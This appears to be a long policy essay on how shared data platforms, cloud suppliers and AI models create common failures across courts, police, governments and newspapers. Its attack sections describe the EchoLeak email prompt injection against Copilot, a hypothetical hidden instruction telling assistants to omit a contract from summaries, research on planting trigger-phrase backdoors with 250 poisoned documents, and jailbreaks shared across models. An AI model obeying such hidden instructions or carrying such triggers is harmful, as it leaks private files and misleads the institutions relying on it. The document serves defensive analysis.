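Suppose a platform merges a student's records with those of a convicted man who has a similar name and the same birth date. A police officer who stops the student sees the convictions. An immigration officer sees a deportation order, and a benefits official handling the student's claim sees that he should be abroad. Each may take the other agencies' entries as confirmation. Agencies with separate records would rarely all confuse the two men, but on a shared platform, one wrong merge leads all three to make the same mistake.

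The immigration part of this example resembles a real British case. Garden Court Chambers' *Greg Ó Ceallaigh KC and Alex Schymyck successfully represent innocent man* (2025), an account from the man's lawyers, describes how he couldn't fly home from a short holiday because the Home Office, the interior ministry, had linked him to another man's criminal record and deportation order. The ministry first accepted that it had probably confused two people with similar details, but then decided that he was the deported man using a false identity, apparently because of a photograph in the other man's file.

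A photograph on file is good evidence only if it got there independently. If the faulty link had put the applicant's own picture there, officials would have compared him with himself. The deported man had also used false identities, which made it harder for the applicant to prove he was someone else. The applicant spent nearly seven months abroad before his lawyers went to court and the Home Office conceded. His lawyers had shown that he was studying at university and visiting his gym and local shops at times when the deported man was in custody.

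The lawyers think a new Home Office database probably caused the error. In May 2024 a minister said that about 46,000 records on the ministry's Person Centric Data Platform had an identity problem, according to Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* (2024). That was about 0.02% of the total, which implies some 230 million records. The ministry had already resolved more than 13,000 of the faulty records. The Independent reported that border staff told a Russian woman details of a Canadian woman's immigration history, although she tried to explain that the system had merged their identities.

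Errors in immigration records can also affect people's dealings with other organizations. In 2016 the immigration inspector found hundreds of cases in which data errors had led banks to refuse people accounts or the authorities to wrongly revoke driving licenses, according to The Register's *Blighty's Home Office database blunders will deprive hundreds of GB driving licences* (2016). Open Rights Group's *Civil society organisations call for ICO to be investigated over eVisas* describes people who couldn't prove their right to work, study or claim benefits because of errors in the newer digital visa records, and the group heard of one man who became homeless.

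### When the tax office used travel records

Shared data can also mislead when it is incomplete. In August 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, began using Home Office travel data on a large scale to find people who claimed child benefit after moving abroad. The data sometimes showed a departure but no return. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland, for example, could appear to have left for good.

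According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), this did less damage in an earlier trial because experienced staff first checked payroll records for evidence that the claimant still worked in Britain, and removed 12% of matches before contacting anyone. HMRC dropped this check for the wider rollout because it had to use temporary staff. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments before hearing from the claimants. Dunton's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 eligible people lost payments without warning.

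The payroll records were useful because they came from employers, not from the airlines that had supplied the travel data. Looking at the same travel record on a second screen would have added nothing. HMRC brought back the payroll check after complaints, press coverage and questions in Parliament, and now gives people a month to prove their eligibility before it stops payments.

The project also found real errors. The auditors estimated that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the rollout involved ineligible claimants, and HMRC put the savings at £60 million. Without other agencies' data, HMRC would have missed these claims, and some might have continued for years.

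### Palantir in three countries

Palantir, an American company founded in 2003, is the best-known supplier of data-fusion platforms. It sells Gotham, mainly to police, military and intelligence customers, and Foundry, a more general product. Two agencies that buy from Palantir both depend on the company. But a faulty update can affect both only if they run the same software, and a wrong record can reach both only if they share data.

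A leaked US Defense Department memo from August 2026 directed up to $243.9 million to Palantir without competition and cited no legal ground for doing so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*). The memo also ordered agencies to find uses for Palantir's software (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*). The funding runs through 2027, and Palantir's existing work for the military includes the Maven Smart System (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*). Maven combines sensor and intelligence data for commanders.

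In October the immigration agency ICE canceled a $5 million to $10 million competition for its visa-vetting system and chose to move the system to Foundry, according to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026). Issues from a 2022 audit of the records remain unresolved, so any errors in them could move too. The military and ICE now share a supplier, but this doesn't show that either can search the other's files.

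In England, Palantir leads the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across the health service. NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023, and it provides for up to 240 organizations, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. The first term ends in March 2027, but the contract allows extensions until 2031. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026), though the MP Martin Wrigley put it at nearly £500 million in a parliamentary debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

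In November 2026 the government extended the contract by two years and promised a new tender, which will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The health minister, James Frith, said the NHS must avoid "over-dependence", but didn't say whether Palantir could bid. Campaigners disagreed about the result. Good Law Project celebrated the end date of March 2029 in *WIN* (2026), while Hegarty objected in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) that ministers could have ended it sooner.

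| Users | What they share | Money and dates | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defense agencies | The company, and the software where they adopt it | Up to $243.9 million through 2027 | Under orders to find uses for the software |
| ICE, for visa vetting | The company and Foundry, with Foundry's other customers | Canceled competition worth $5–10 million | Moving to Foundry |
| NHS organizations in England | Software and linked health data | Up to £330 million over seven years, awarded in 2023 | Contract due to end in March 2029 |
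| Police in Hesse, Germany | Software and linked police data | Legal basis from 2018 | New rules since a 2023 judgment |
| Home Office and HMRC | Travel data | £60 million in estimated savings from the first rollout | Restarted in March 2026 with more checks |

An error in an English patient's record therefore has no known way of reaching the police in Hesse. The link between the Home Office and HMRC involves less technology but is more likely to spread a wrong record. The auditors' summary doesn't name Palantir or any other platform supplier in that case, and neither do the lawyers for the man who couldn't fly home. Those two harms are well documented, but they are evidence only about shared records.

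### The German judgment

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, challenged the police law in Hesse, the first German state to buy Gotham. Hesse's police used their version, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. Hamburg had a similar law but hadn't used it yet. In February 2023 Germany's constitutional court found the main data-analysis powers in both laws unconstitutional.

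The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that linking records can intrude on people's privacy even if the police collected each record lawfully. A search across many databases can reveal relationships that appear in none of them and produce something close to a full profile of a person. The intrusion is greater when the analysis covers more data, uses more powerful methods, makes more errors or is harder to retrace.

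The court therefore let the legal requirements vary with the severity of the intrusion. For the most intrusive analysis, police need an "identifiable danger" to something as important as a person's life or liberty. Legislators can set a lower threshold if they tightly limit the data and methods. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed almost unlimited data and even self-learning AI without requiring such a danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. In the meantime, Hesse's police had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from the most intrusive surveillance.

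The judges warned that automated analysis could lead police to suspect innocent people whose data had entered the system for some other reason. Their warning was about what the laws allowed, and the court's summary doesn't describe anyone this had happened to.

The ruling didn't stop German police from using such platforms. Bavaria's interior minister said the same day that the state would write a new legal basis for its system, according to *Herrmann* (Euro Security, 2023). *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) reports that federal and state governments have since started a wave of legislation, and that two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. Police in several states now use automated analysis, and bills would extend it to the federal criminal police and the Federal Police, according to *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026).

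Critics say that legislators used the powers the court allowed but neglected the limits it set. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the simplest safeguard, restricting which databases feed the platform. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently pooling data on suspects, victims and witnesses is unconstitutional even before anybody runs a search, because the laws set no time limits for keeping it. Both objections would also apply to a German replacement for Palantir, since neither depends on who made the software.

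### What the logs can show

Palantir usually tells its critics that customers own and control their data. British ministers have said much the same. In March 2026 Baroness Merron told the House of Lords that Palantir acts on NHS England's instructions and that access to the data is "fully auditable", according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). If this is right, the company can't lawfully use patient records as it pleases. But customer control doesn't protect anyone against a false merge, since an agency can own and control a record that is wrong.

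Good logs on a shared platform could make oversight easier than it is with separate databases. Suppose a police officer looks up a former partner in five of those databases. An inspector may have to ask five administrators for evidence, and some of the databases may have kept none. A shared platform can list all five searches together. It can also show which record an official relied on and help the agency find everyone who saw that record before it was corrected.

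Joining databases can also prevent missed warnings. Hesse and Hamburg told the constitutional court that police using ordinary searches often can't find signs of terrorism or organized crime in time. The court accepted that automated analysis could find information that less intrusive methods would miss.

But outsiders need reliable information about the platform to check how an agency uses it. In June 2026 a British health minister apologized because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, an official watchdog for health data, incorrect information about access to the Federated Data Platform. She called it a documentation error that hadn't affected the safeguards (Digital Health, *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026), but the watchdog had still been working from a wrong description. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, sees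 a similar danger in Germany, where ministers must answer to parliament for police software they may not understand.

A platform can also remove a check that depended on delay. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that some of the bureaucratic friction such software eliminates serves to control the police. When an officer has to request a file from another agency, someone there can ask why. On the night of martial law in Seoul, Colonel Kim could delay the troops' helicopters because they needed his clearance. If software had granted clearance to anyone with the right permissions, it would have logged the flight, but Kim would not have had the chance to refuse it.

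## What happens when a shared cloud or software supplier fails?

Institutions that share no records can still lose their tools in the same hour if they depend on the same supplier. On November 12, 2026, many customers lost access to Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email, the messaging and meeting program Teams, and Copilot. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), though its severity varied by region and over time. Courts, police forces, ministries and legislatures lost email or other tools.

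### How one defect stopped most of the servers

Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes a defect in the gateway servers that carry email traffic to Microsoft 365. Microsoft introduced the defect in July, in an update meant to fix an earlier problem. It had no effect except under certain loads, when too many processes on a server could queue for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding.

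Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The queues are worse on newer machines with more cores, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft then released the update over several weeks, saw no problems, and ran it worldwide for more than three months.

About 15 hours before the main outage, Teams developed a fault and its traffic switched automatically to a backup route. Microsoft describes its two gateway systems as independent and different from each other, but the backup route for Teams was the gateway that also carried email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity was already out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, while the final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. North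 American traffic then reached its daily peak. According to the final report, the gateway would normally have coped with these conditions and failed only because of the defect.

When one of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers, which then ran into the same defect. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Losing 14% of servers raises the load on each of the others to about 1.16 times its usual level (1 / 0.86), and losing 80% raises it to five times. Microsoft separates its infrastructure into units to contain this kind of failure, but another fault let it spread from region to region.

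Engineers took about three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers, not a rise in overall traffic. When they restarted the servers, the waiting traffic soon overwhelmed them again. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. Its usual tools for undoing an update couldn't quickly remove one that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code.

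This was a cascade inside Microsoft and a common-cause failure for its customers. The switch in Teams traffic also coupled two systems that Microsoft had kept separate. Without the switch, Teams users might have had a longer outage of their own, but the email gateway would have had less traffic to handle.

### What stopped in courts, police forces and governments

Maine's courts warned that a Microsoft outage might have kept them from receiving emailed requests for protection orders, which people file urgently when they fear harm from someone (Lotz, 2026, *Microsoft outage hits courts, Congress*). US Justice Department lawyers asked for more time in a lawsuit by Democratic congresswoman Joyce Beatty over President Trump's takeover of the Kennedy Center, an arts venue in Washington. They said the outage had kept them from "completing the necessary coordination". Beatty's lawyers reported problems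 too, so the same outage had disrupted both sides of a dispute between a member of Congress and the president.

The outage disrupted the trial of nine men accused of rape in Manchester, according to *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026). Maurice Greene, a judge in the city, sent jurors home and told them they were seeing for themselves the risk of relying too heavily on technology (*Wlk. Brytania*, Nasz Dziennik, 2026). Scottish courts delayed some hearings, and the UK Supreme Court stopped receiving email. The Supreme Court of the Philippines said it was also affected.

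British police forces could not receive crime reports through their websites and asked people to telephone. Police Scotland's officers could not receive email, and London's Metropolitan Police reported similar problems. The civil service had few other ways to send written messages, since as many as 99% of British civil servants, including those at the Ministry of Defence, communicate through Microsoft's products.

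In Washington, a congressional staffer posted that "your Legislative Branch is currently paralyzed by the Outlook outage". ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that city employees in Austin, Texas, could not send or receive email. New York warned residents that city agencies might be slow to reply.

News accounts of the outage don't name a newspaper or broadcaster that lost its tools. Newsrooms may have had the same trouble as everyone else and worked around it, or reporters may have thought hospitals and courts made a better story. The only effect on journalists in these accounts is that Thames Valley Police, whose email wasn't working, told them to phone with their questions. Newsquest's reporters may have lost the Copilot agent that drafts their records requests, but this is unconfirmed.

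Three of the four kinds of check therefore lost tools on the same day. The accounts don't describe any abuse that went unstopped as a result, and much of the lost work could wait. A court can hold a hearing a week later or extend a deadline. Gissou Nia, a lawyer at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, pointed out to Lotz that an urgent request for a court order can't wait. If the request is delayed, the person it concerns may have left the country or emptied a bank account by the time the court reads it.

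A day-long outage can also be long enough to matter in a political crisis. In Seoul, an outage as long as Microsoft's could have started before the president declared martial law and continued until well after parliament voted to end it.

### What kept working

Emergency crews around Phoenix, Arizona, kept responding to calls while their agencies had trouble with email (Caffrey, 2026, *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue*). The most likely reason is that emergency calls and dispatch ran on other systems. The UK Supreme Court's online portal and contact forms also worked normally, presumably because they didn't depend on the court's email. Baltimore reported that city services were running as usual and that only email was delayed.

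Elsewhere, British police went back to taking reports by phone, and some hospital staff went back to paper records. Shay Cleary, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, told Lotz that courts typically have manual backup plans. These plans only work if the backup doesn't rely on the failed supplier. Several American cities warned that the outage had affected their phone systems as well as their email, so telling people to phone instead would have been little use there. Many institutions posted public updates on X, which they could still reach.

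Ian Murray, a British minister, told Parliament that there had been "no major critical service impacts", that emergency departments had stayed open and that public bodies had plans in place. Breese reports that hospitals canceled some appointments and operations, including caesareans. Both accounts can be true if "critical" means only emergency care. Murray also conceded that a longer outage could have been more serious, as it could wherever staff rely on manual methods. Staff can keep notes on paper for a day, but someone has to enter them all afterwards, and until then people in other buildings can't read them.

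### When another data center helps

Cloud companies protect their customers from local accidents by running data centers in several places. In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones struck Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings, cut power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that more drone activity disrupted the sites weeks later, and that customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centers.

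In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in Google's London region, and services failed for about six hours. The outage affected courts, hospitals and banks, and KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* also mentions public-sector websites. Whether the failure was in London or in the Gulf, a court that kept a working copy of its system in another region could have switched to it.

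Another data center helps much less if it runs the same faulty software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The update caused crashes immediately, so a gradual release would have limited the harm. Microsoft released its July 2026 update gradually, but that didn't catch the defect because nothing triggered it for three months.

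Configuration mistakes can spread in a similar way. On October 29, 2025, a bad configuration change to part of Microsoft's Azure cloud led to an outage of 8 hours and 20 minutes, according to Microsoft's service notice *MO1181369* (2025). CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* judged it less disruptive than an AWS failure the week before, for which one estimate put possible losses at up to $581 million. For the November 2026 outage, Law360's *Microsoft Outage Could Trigger New Biz Interruption Disputes* gives an estimate of up to $500 million in insured losses alone. These figures measure lost business, so they leave out harms such as an emailed request for a protection order that nobody receives.

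Some institutions may not know which supplier has failed, and a court can't plan for losing a supplier it doesn't know it uses. In February 2026 a cleanup program at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses, and the disruption lasted six hours. Haranas cites the monitoring company ThousandEyes, which found the outage especially hard to diagnose because those affected might not have recognized Cloudflare as the source.

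A large cloud supplier may well be more reliable than anything a court could run for itself. To take an invented example, suppose a court and a police force each run their own servers, and each is down four days a year at unrelated times. Both will be down on the same day about once in 23 years. If they move to a shared cloud supplier that fails one day a year, each has fewer outages, but joint outages happen about 23 times as often. A careful manager in either institution could still reasonably choose the shared supplier, because it reduces that institution's own outages and neither manager is responsible for how often the two fail together.

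### What AI adds

ABC News reported that Microsoft had ruled out AI agents as the cause of the November outage. Most of the disruption came from the loss of email, which courts and police forces depended on long before they had AI assistants, so an almost identical outage could have happened in 2020.

AI increases the number of tasks that stop when a service fails. Microsoft's final report lists Copilot among the services that failed, so staff who used it for summaries or first drafts lost that help along with their email. A second AI assistant might not have been a reliable backup, because Anthropic said the Microsoft outage had affected some services involving Claude. Anthropic also had errors on the Friday, which *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists as a separate incident, with no published details of what went wrong. AI services fail at other times too, and Haranas includes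 outages of Claude in August and of Google's Gemini among the year's ten biggest.

Losing an AI assistant does more harm when fewer people remain to do the work. Suppose a public records office receives 100 requests a day. Its staff can answer up to 110 with the assistant but only 40 by hand. A one-day outage leaves 60 requests unanswered, and the office needs six days to catch up. If the staff are out of practice and manage only 20 by hand, the backlog is 80 requests and takes eight days to clear. An office with enough staff to answer all 100 by hand would have no backlog, but it would also have saved nothing on salaries.

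The claim that AI leaves fewer staff practiced in doing the work by hand has less support than the claim that more tasks stop. The November outage is a weak test of it because people mainly had to manage without email and many of the AI tools were new. *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026) notes that the English health service had agreed to its Copilot rollout only that year. Staff who learned to write minutes or summarize a file before 2026 can presumably still do it, but the risk is greater for people who join later and never learn.

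Some more direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. Spotting growths on a screen is also very different from reading a case file. The result makes a loss of skill in courts and newsrooms plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how large that loss would be or how long it would take.

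AI may also be making outages more common because AI models now find security flaws in software very quickly. Technical staff then hurry to install fixes, called patches, before attackers exploit the flaws. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to outages at banks and on an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed AI-related security patching for the outages.

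Hochstein, who writes about software failures, collected reports on nine outages between November 12 and 17 and found explicit evidence of security patching only at the NSA, where a patch for flaws discovered the month before slowed a classified network. JPMorgan Chase attributed its problems to a software bug in on-premises hardware. Microsoft's July update was also a fix, but in its account, the company doesn't connect it to flaws found by AI.

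Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test patches fully. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. In the meantime, a court and a police force that run the same software may receive the same urgent patch in the same week. If the patch is faulty and both install it immediately, their systems could fail at the same time.

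## Can one attack reach several institutions at once?

An attacker who knows of an unpatched flaw in common software can use it against everyone who runs that software. Attackers can also slip malicious code into a component or update that many organizations install, or exploit a weakness in an AI model that many of them use. Unlike an accidental outage, an attack can come at a moment the attacker chooses. The attacker may also prefer to read an institution's files in secret rather than shut down its systems.

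### Common software and its updates

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents. Victims included the agency in charge of the US nuclear weapons stockpile. The flaws affected only servers run by the organizations using them, not Microsoft's cloud version, and those organizations had to install the patches themselves.

In 2020 attackers had used a different route, hiding malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program from the American company SolarWinds. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that SolarWinds sent the infected updates to about 18,000 users, starting as early as March 2020. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into far fewer organizations. The US cybersecurity agency didn't issue its emergency directive until mid-December.

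The breach apparently reached both the federal courts' filing system and the email of the Justice Department, which argues cases in those courts, according to ABA Journal's *Federal court documents and DOJ emails compromised in cybersecurity breach*. Lawyers warned that information from criminal cases could be used for blackmail or jeopardize investigations. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021) confirmed that the judiciary had stopped using Orion and was investigating an "apparent compromise" of the filing system, but didn't say that the attackers had got in through Orion.

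The courts stayed open but moved their most sensitive filings to paper or thumb drives and stored them on computers not connected to the filing system. Most other sealed documents, including most filings about defendants who cooperate with prosecutors, could stay where they were.

### A compromised AI component

LiteLLM is free software that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one connection. An institution might use it to switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The institution would then depend less on any one company, but all its requests would pass through LiteLLM.

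The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began when attackers compromised Trivy, a program that developers use to scan software for flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy before each release, and they believe the attackers used it to steal the credentials for publishing new versions. On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public library of Python code. These versions collected passwords and access keys, including keys to cloud services and databases, from the computers they ran on, as LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains.

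LiteLLM said the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version automatically. Programs that specified an earlier version, including LiteLLM's official ready-made package, didn't receive the malicious code.

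The number of organizations the attackers harmed is uncertain. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed about 2,500, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), but CloudSEK reconstructed that figure and didn't confirm each case. The organizations SC Media lists as possibly affected are technology companies, such as Nvidia and Samsung, not courts or newspapers.

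The compromised version of Trivy also reached the European Commission, through its normal software updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that this was how attackers got a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some messages, and another group published it. The data came from websites hosted for as many as 71 clients, at least 29 of them EU bodies outside the Commission. CERT-EU doesn't name those bodies, so it isn't clear whether they include any that act as checks on the Commission, such as the EU's court or its auditors. The attackers didn't alter any websites or take any offline.

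PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing a new version, so that security researchers have time to find malicious code. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it would also delay urgent patches unless the institution made an exception for them. A wait that short would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, which went unnoticed for months.

### Instructions hidden in a document

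Attackers can also exploit an AI assistant through the documents it reads. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for Copilot, and if Copilot followed them, it could send the attacker private information from the recipient's files and messages without the recipient clicking on anything.

The underlying problem is that a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and can't always distinguish the two. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim co-founder Adir Gruss said, "Imagine a person that does everything he reads." He thought the same weakness could affect other companies' assistants, and that a lasting fix would require redesigning them.

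Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency's assessment in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, supports this by listing exploitation as "none". Researchers disclosed another Copilot flaw in June 2026. Microsoft fixed it too and said there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web.

Separate accounts normally prevent a court and a newspaper from seeing each other's files, but the 2025 flaw could have let an outsider get information from both. An attacker could have sent much the same email to a judge and a reporter to try to learn how the judge planned to rule and who the reporter's sources were.

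Besides making an assistant leak information, hidden instructions might make it produce misleading summaries. Suppose a company under investigation submits a 400-page report with a hidden instruction to leave one contract out of any summary. The regulator, the court and the newspaper all receive the same file. If their assistants all follow the instruction, the company has misled three institutions with one document, without breaking into any of them. A person who reads the contract itself would be unaffected. This scenario is an inference from how the Copilot flaw worked, and nobody is known to have done it.

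### Corrupted training data

Attackers could also tamper with a model before anyone buys it. Much training text comes from public websites, so an attacker can use data poisoning, which means posting documents that teach a model to behave differently when it sees a certain phrase. The model works normally until the phrase appears, so a court that tested it before buying would probably find nothing wrong. Engineers call a fault that does nothing until particular conditions trigger it a latent defect. Microsoft's email servers also had a latent defect, but nobody had planted it or knew what would trigger it.

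*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many such documents an attacker would need. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested.

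Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training text, such as 0.1%. That share would be about 7,000 poisoned documents of average length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. The attack worked with 250 documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The researchers didn't test whether poisoning could make a model subtly favor one side in its summaries, which would be harder to notice than gibberish. They showed that poisoned examples in a later stage of training could make a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the effects of the poisoning.

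Anthropic cautions that the finding may not hold for larger models or more complex behavior. It also says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not writing enough of them. But different companies' training text overlaps, so poisoned pages that got past one company's filters could get past another's. Institutions that had deliberately bought different models might then share a trigger, though the experiment didn't test this.

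### Weaknesses shared across models

Using different companies' models protects institutions from a single attack only if an attack that works on one model fails on the others. Security tests usually measure how often attacks succeed against each model separately, not how many attacks would be needed to break them all. Suppose four institutions each use a different model, and each model has one weakness. An attacker needs only one attack if the models share the same weakness, but four if each weakness is different. Testing each model separately would give the same result in both cases.

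Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that captures the difference:

systemic robustness = smallest number of different attacks that together break the chosen share of models / number of models

If the aim is to break every model across the four institutions, the result is 1/4 when the models share the same weaknesses and 4/4, or 1, when their weaknesses all differ. A low value means a few attacks are enough.

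The researchers tested groups of open models before and after training them on the outputs of the same stronger model. They counted a model as broken if an attack got it to give a harmful answer. After the shared training, fewer attacks were enough to break every model in the group:

| Stage | Average attacks to break all six models | Average attacks to break all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Before shared training | 3.3 | 5.4 |
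| After training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| After further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

The eight models came from five developers, so having several suppliers didn't prevent the decline. In a third group, of ten small models, systemic robustness fell by 15%, while the models' average individual resistance fell by 5.3%.

Some of the decline may have come from the additional training, which can weaken a model's safeguards whichever model is the teacher. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers had direct access to them, which most attackers don't have with closed commercial models. Getting a model to answer a harmful request is also different from getting it to leave a contract out of a summary. The result supports the idea that models from different companies can share weaknesses, but the numbers are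 weak evidence of how often an attack would work on the products that courts and newspapers use.

### When one supplier repairs everyone's system

A shared supplier can also repair every customer's system at once. Microsoft fixed the 2025 Copilot flaw on its own servers without customers having to do anything, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. A local newspaper with no security staff got the repair as soon as a large ministry did. The SharePoint flaws, by contrast, left each organization that ran its own server exposed until it installed the patch.

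Suppose a court, a newspaper, a ministry and a police force run the same program on their own servers. A week after a patch comes out, each has an independent 20% chance of not having installed it. The chance that at least one is still exposed is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). If one supplier ran the program for all four and had installed the patch, none would be exposed.

All four institutions use the same program, so before a patch exists, a newly discovered flaw leaves them all exposed, no matter who runs the servers. Moving off a shared cloud therefore does little to protect them. Using different software would do more, provided it didn't have the same flaw.

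Customers also have to wait for the supplier to fix a flaw. Aim reported the Copilot flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft took five months to fix it. Gruss called that very slow, but said that the type of flaw was new and that Microsoft had found further problems after a first attempt in April. Customers couldn't repair Copilot themselves, and most presumably didn't know about the flaw. They could still have limited the damage by giving Copilot access to fewer documents, a precaution the security company Varonis recommended after the 2026 flaw.

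A large supplier can afford security specialists that a court or a newsroom can't, but many institutions may also depend on a small supplier without realizing it. After the March attack, LiteLLM brought in outside investigators and rebuilt its release process with stronger safeguards. In May it accidentally published a file containing a key to one of its internal tools. It removed the file but didn't cancel the key, and in October an attacker used the key to distribute another malicious version. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

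### What attackers have disabled so far

No attack on an AI model appears to have disabled two of the four institutions. The SolarWinds attackers reached courts and government departments, but they used ordinary network software and took information without stopping either institution's work. The attacks on LiteLLM targeted the software around AI models, not the models themselves.

A cyber incident in October 2026 stopped part of the courts' work across the United States. The defense company BAE Systems runs the center that sends notices for all federal bankruptcy courts. From October 9 the center could not send them to creditors and others involved in bankruptcy cases, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident halts U.S. bankruptcy court notices nationwide* (2026). The courts still accepted filings and held hearings, and people could ask for more time. Of the four institutions, the incident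 affected only the courts, and there is no indication that an AI model was involved.

The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. People notice within hours when an attack disables a court, but an attacker who uses a model to read files or slant summaries has a strong reason to avoid disrupting the court's work.

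## Who decides how a shared model behaves, and who can withdraw it?

Developers and governments can change or withdraw a shared model without attacking it. The developer can retrain it or rewrite its instructions. A government can order its agencies to stop using it, or impose sanctions that frighten suppliers away from a court. Each of these has happened since 2025.

### From a written rule to an answer

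A behavior specification is a developer's written account of how its model should act, what it should refuse and which defaults it should follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its specification, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude is *Claude's Constitution* (2026).

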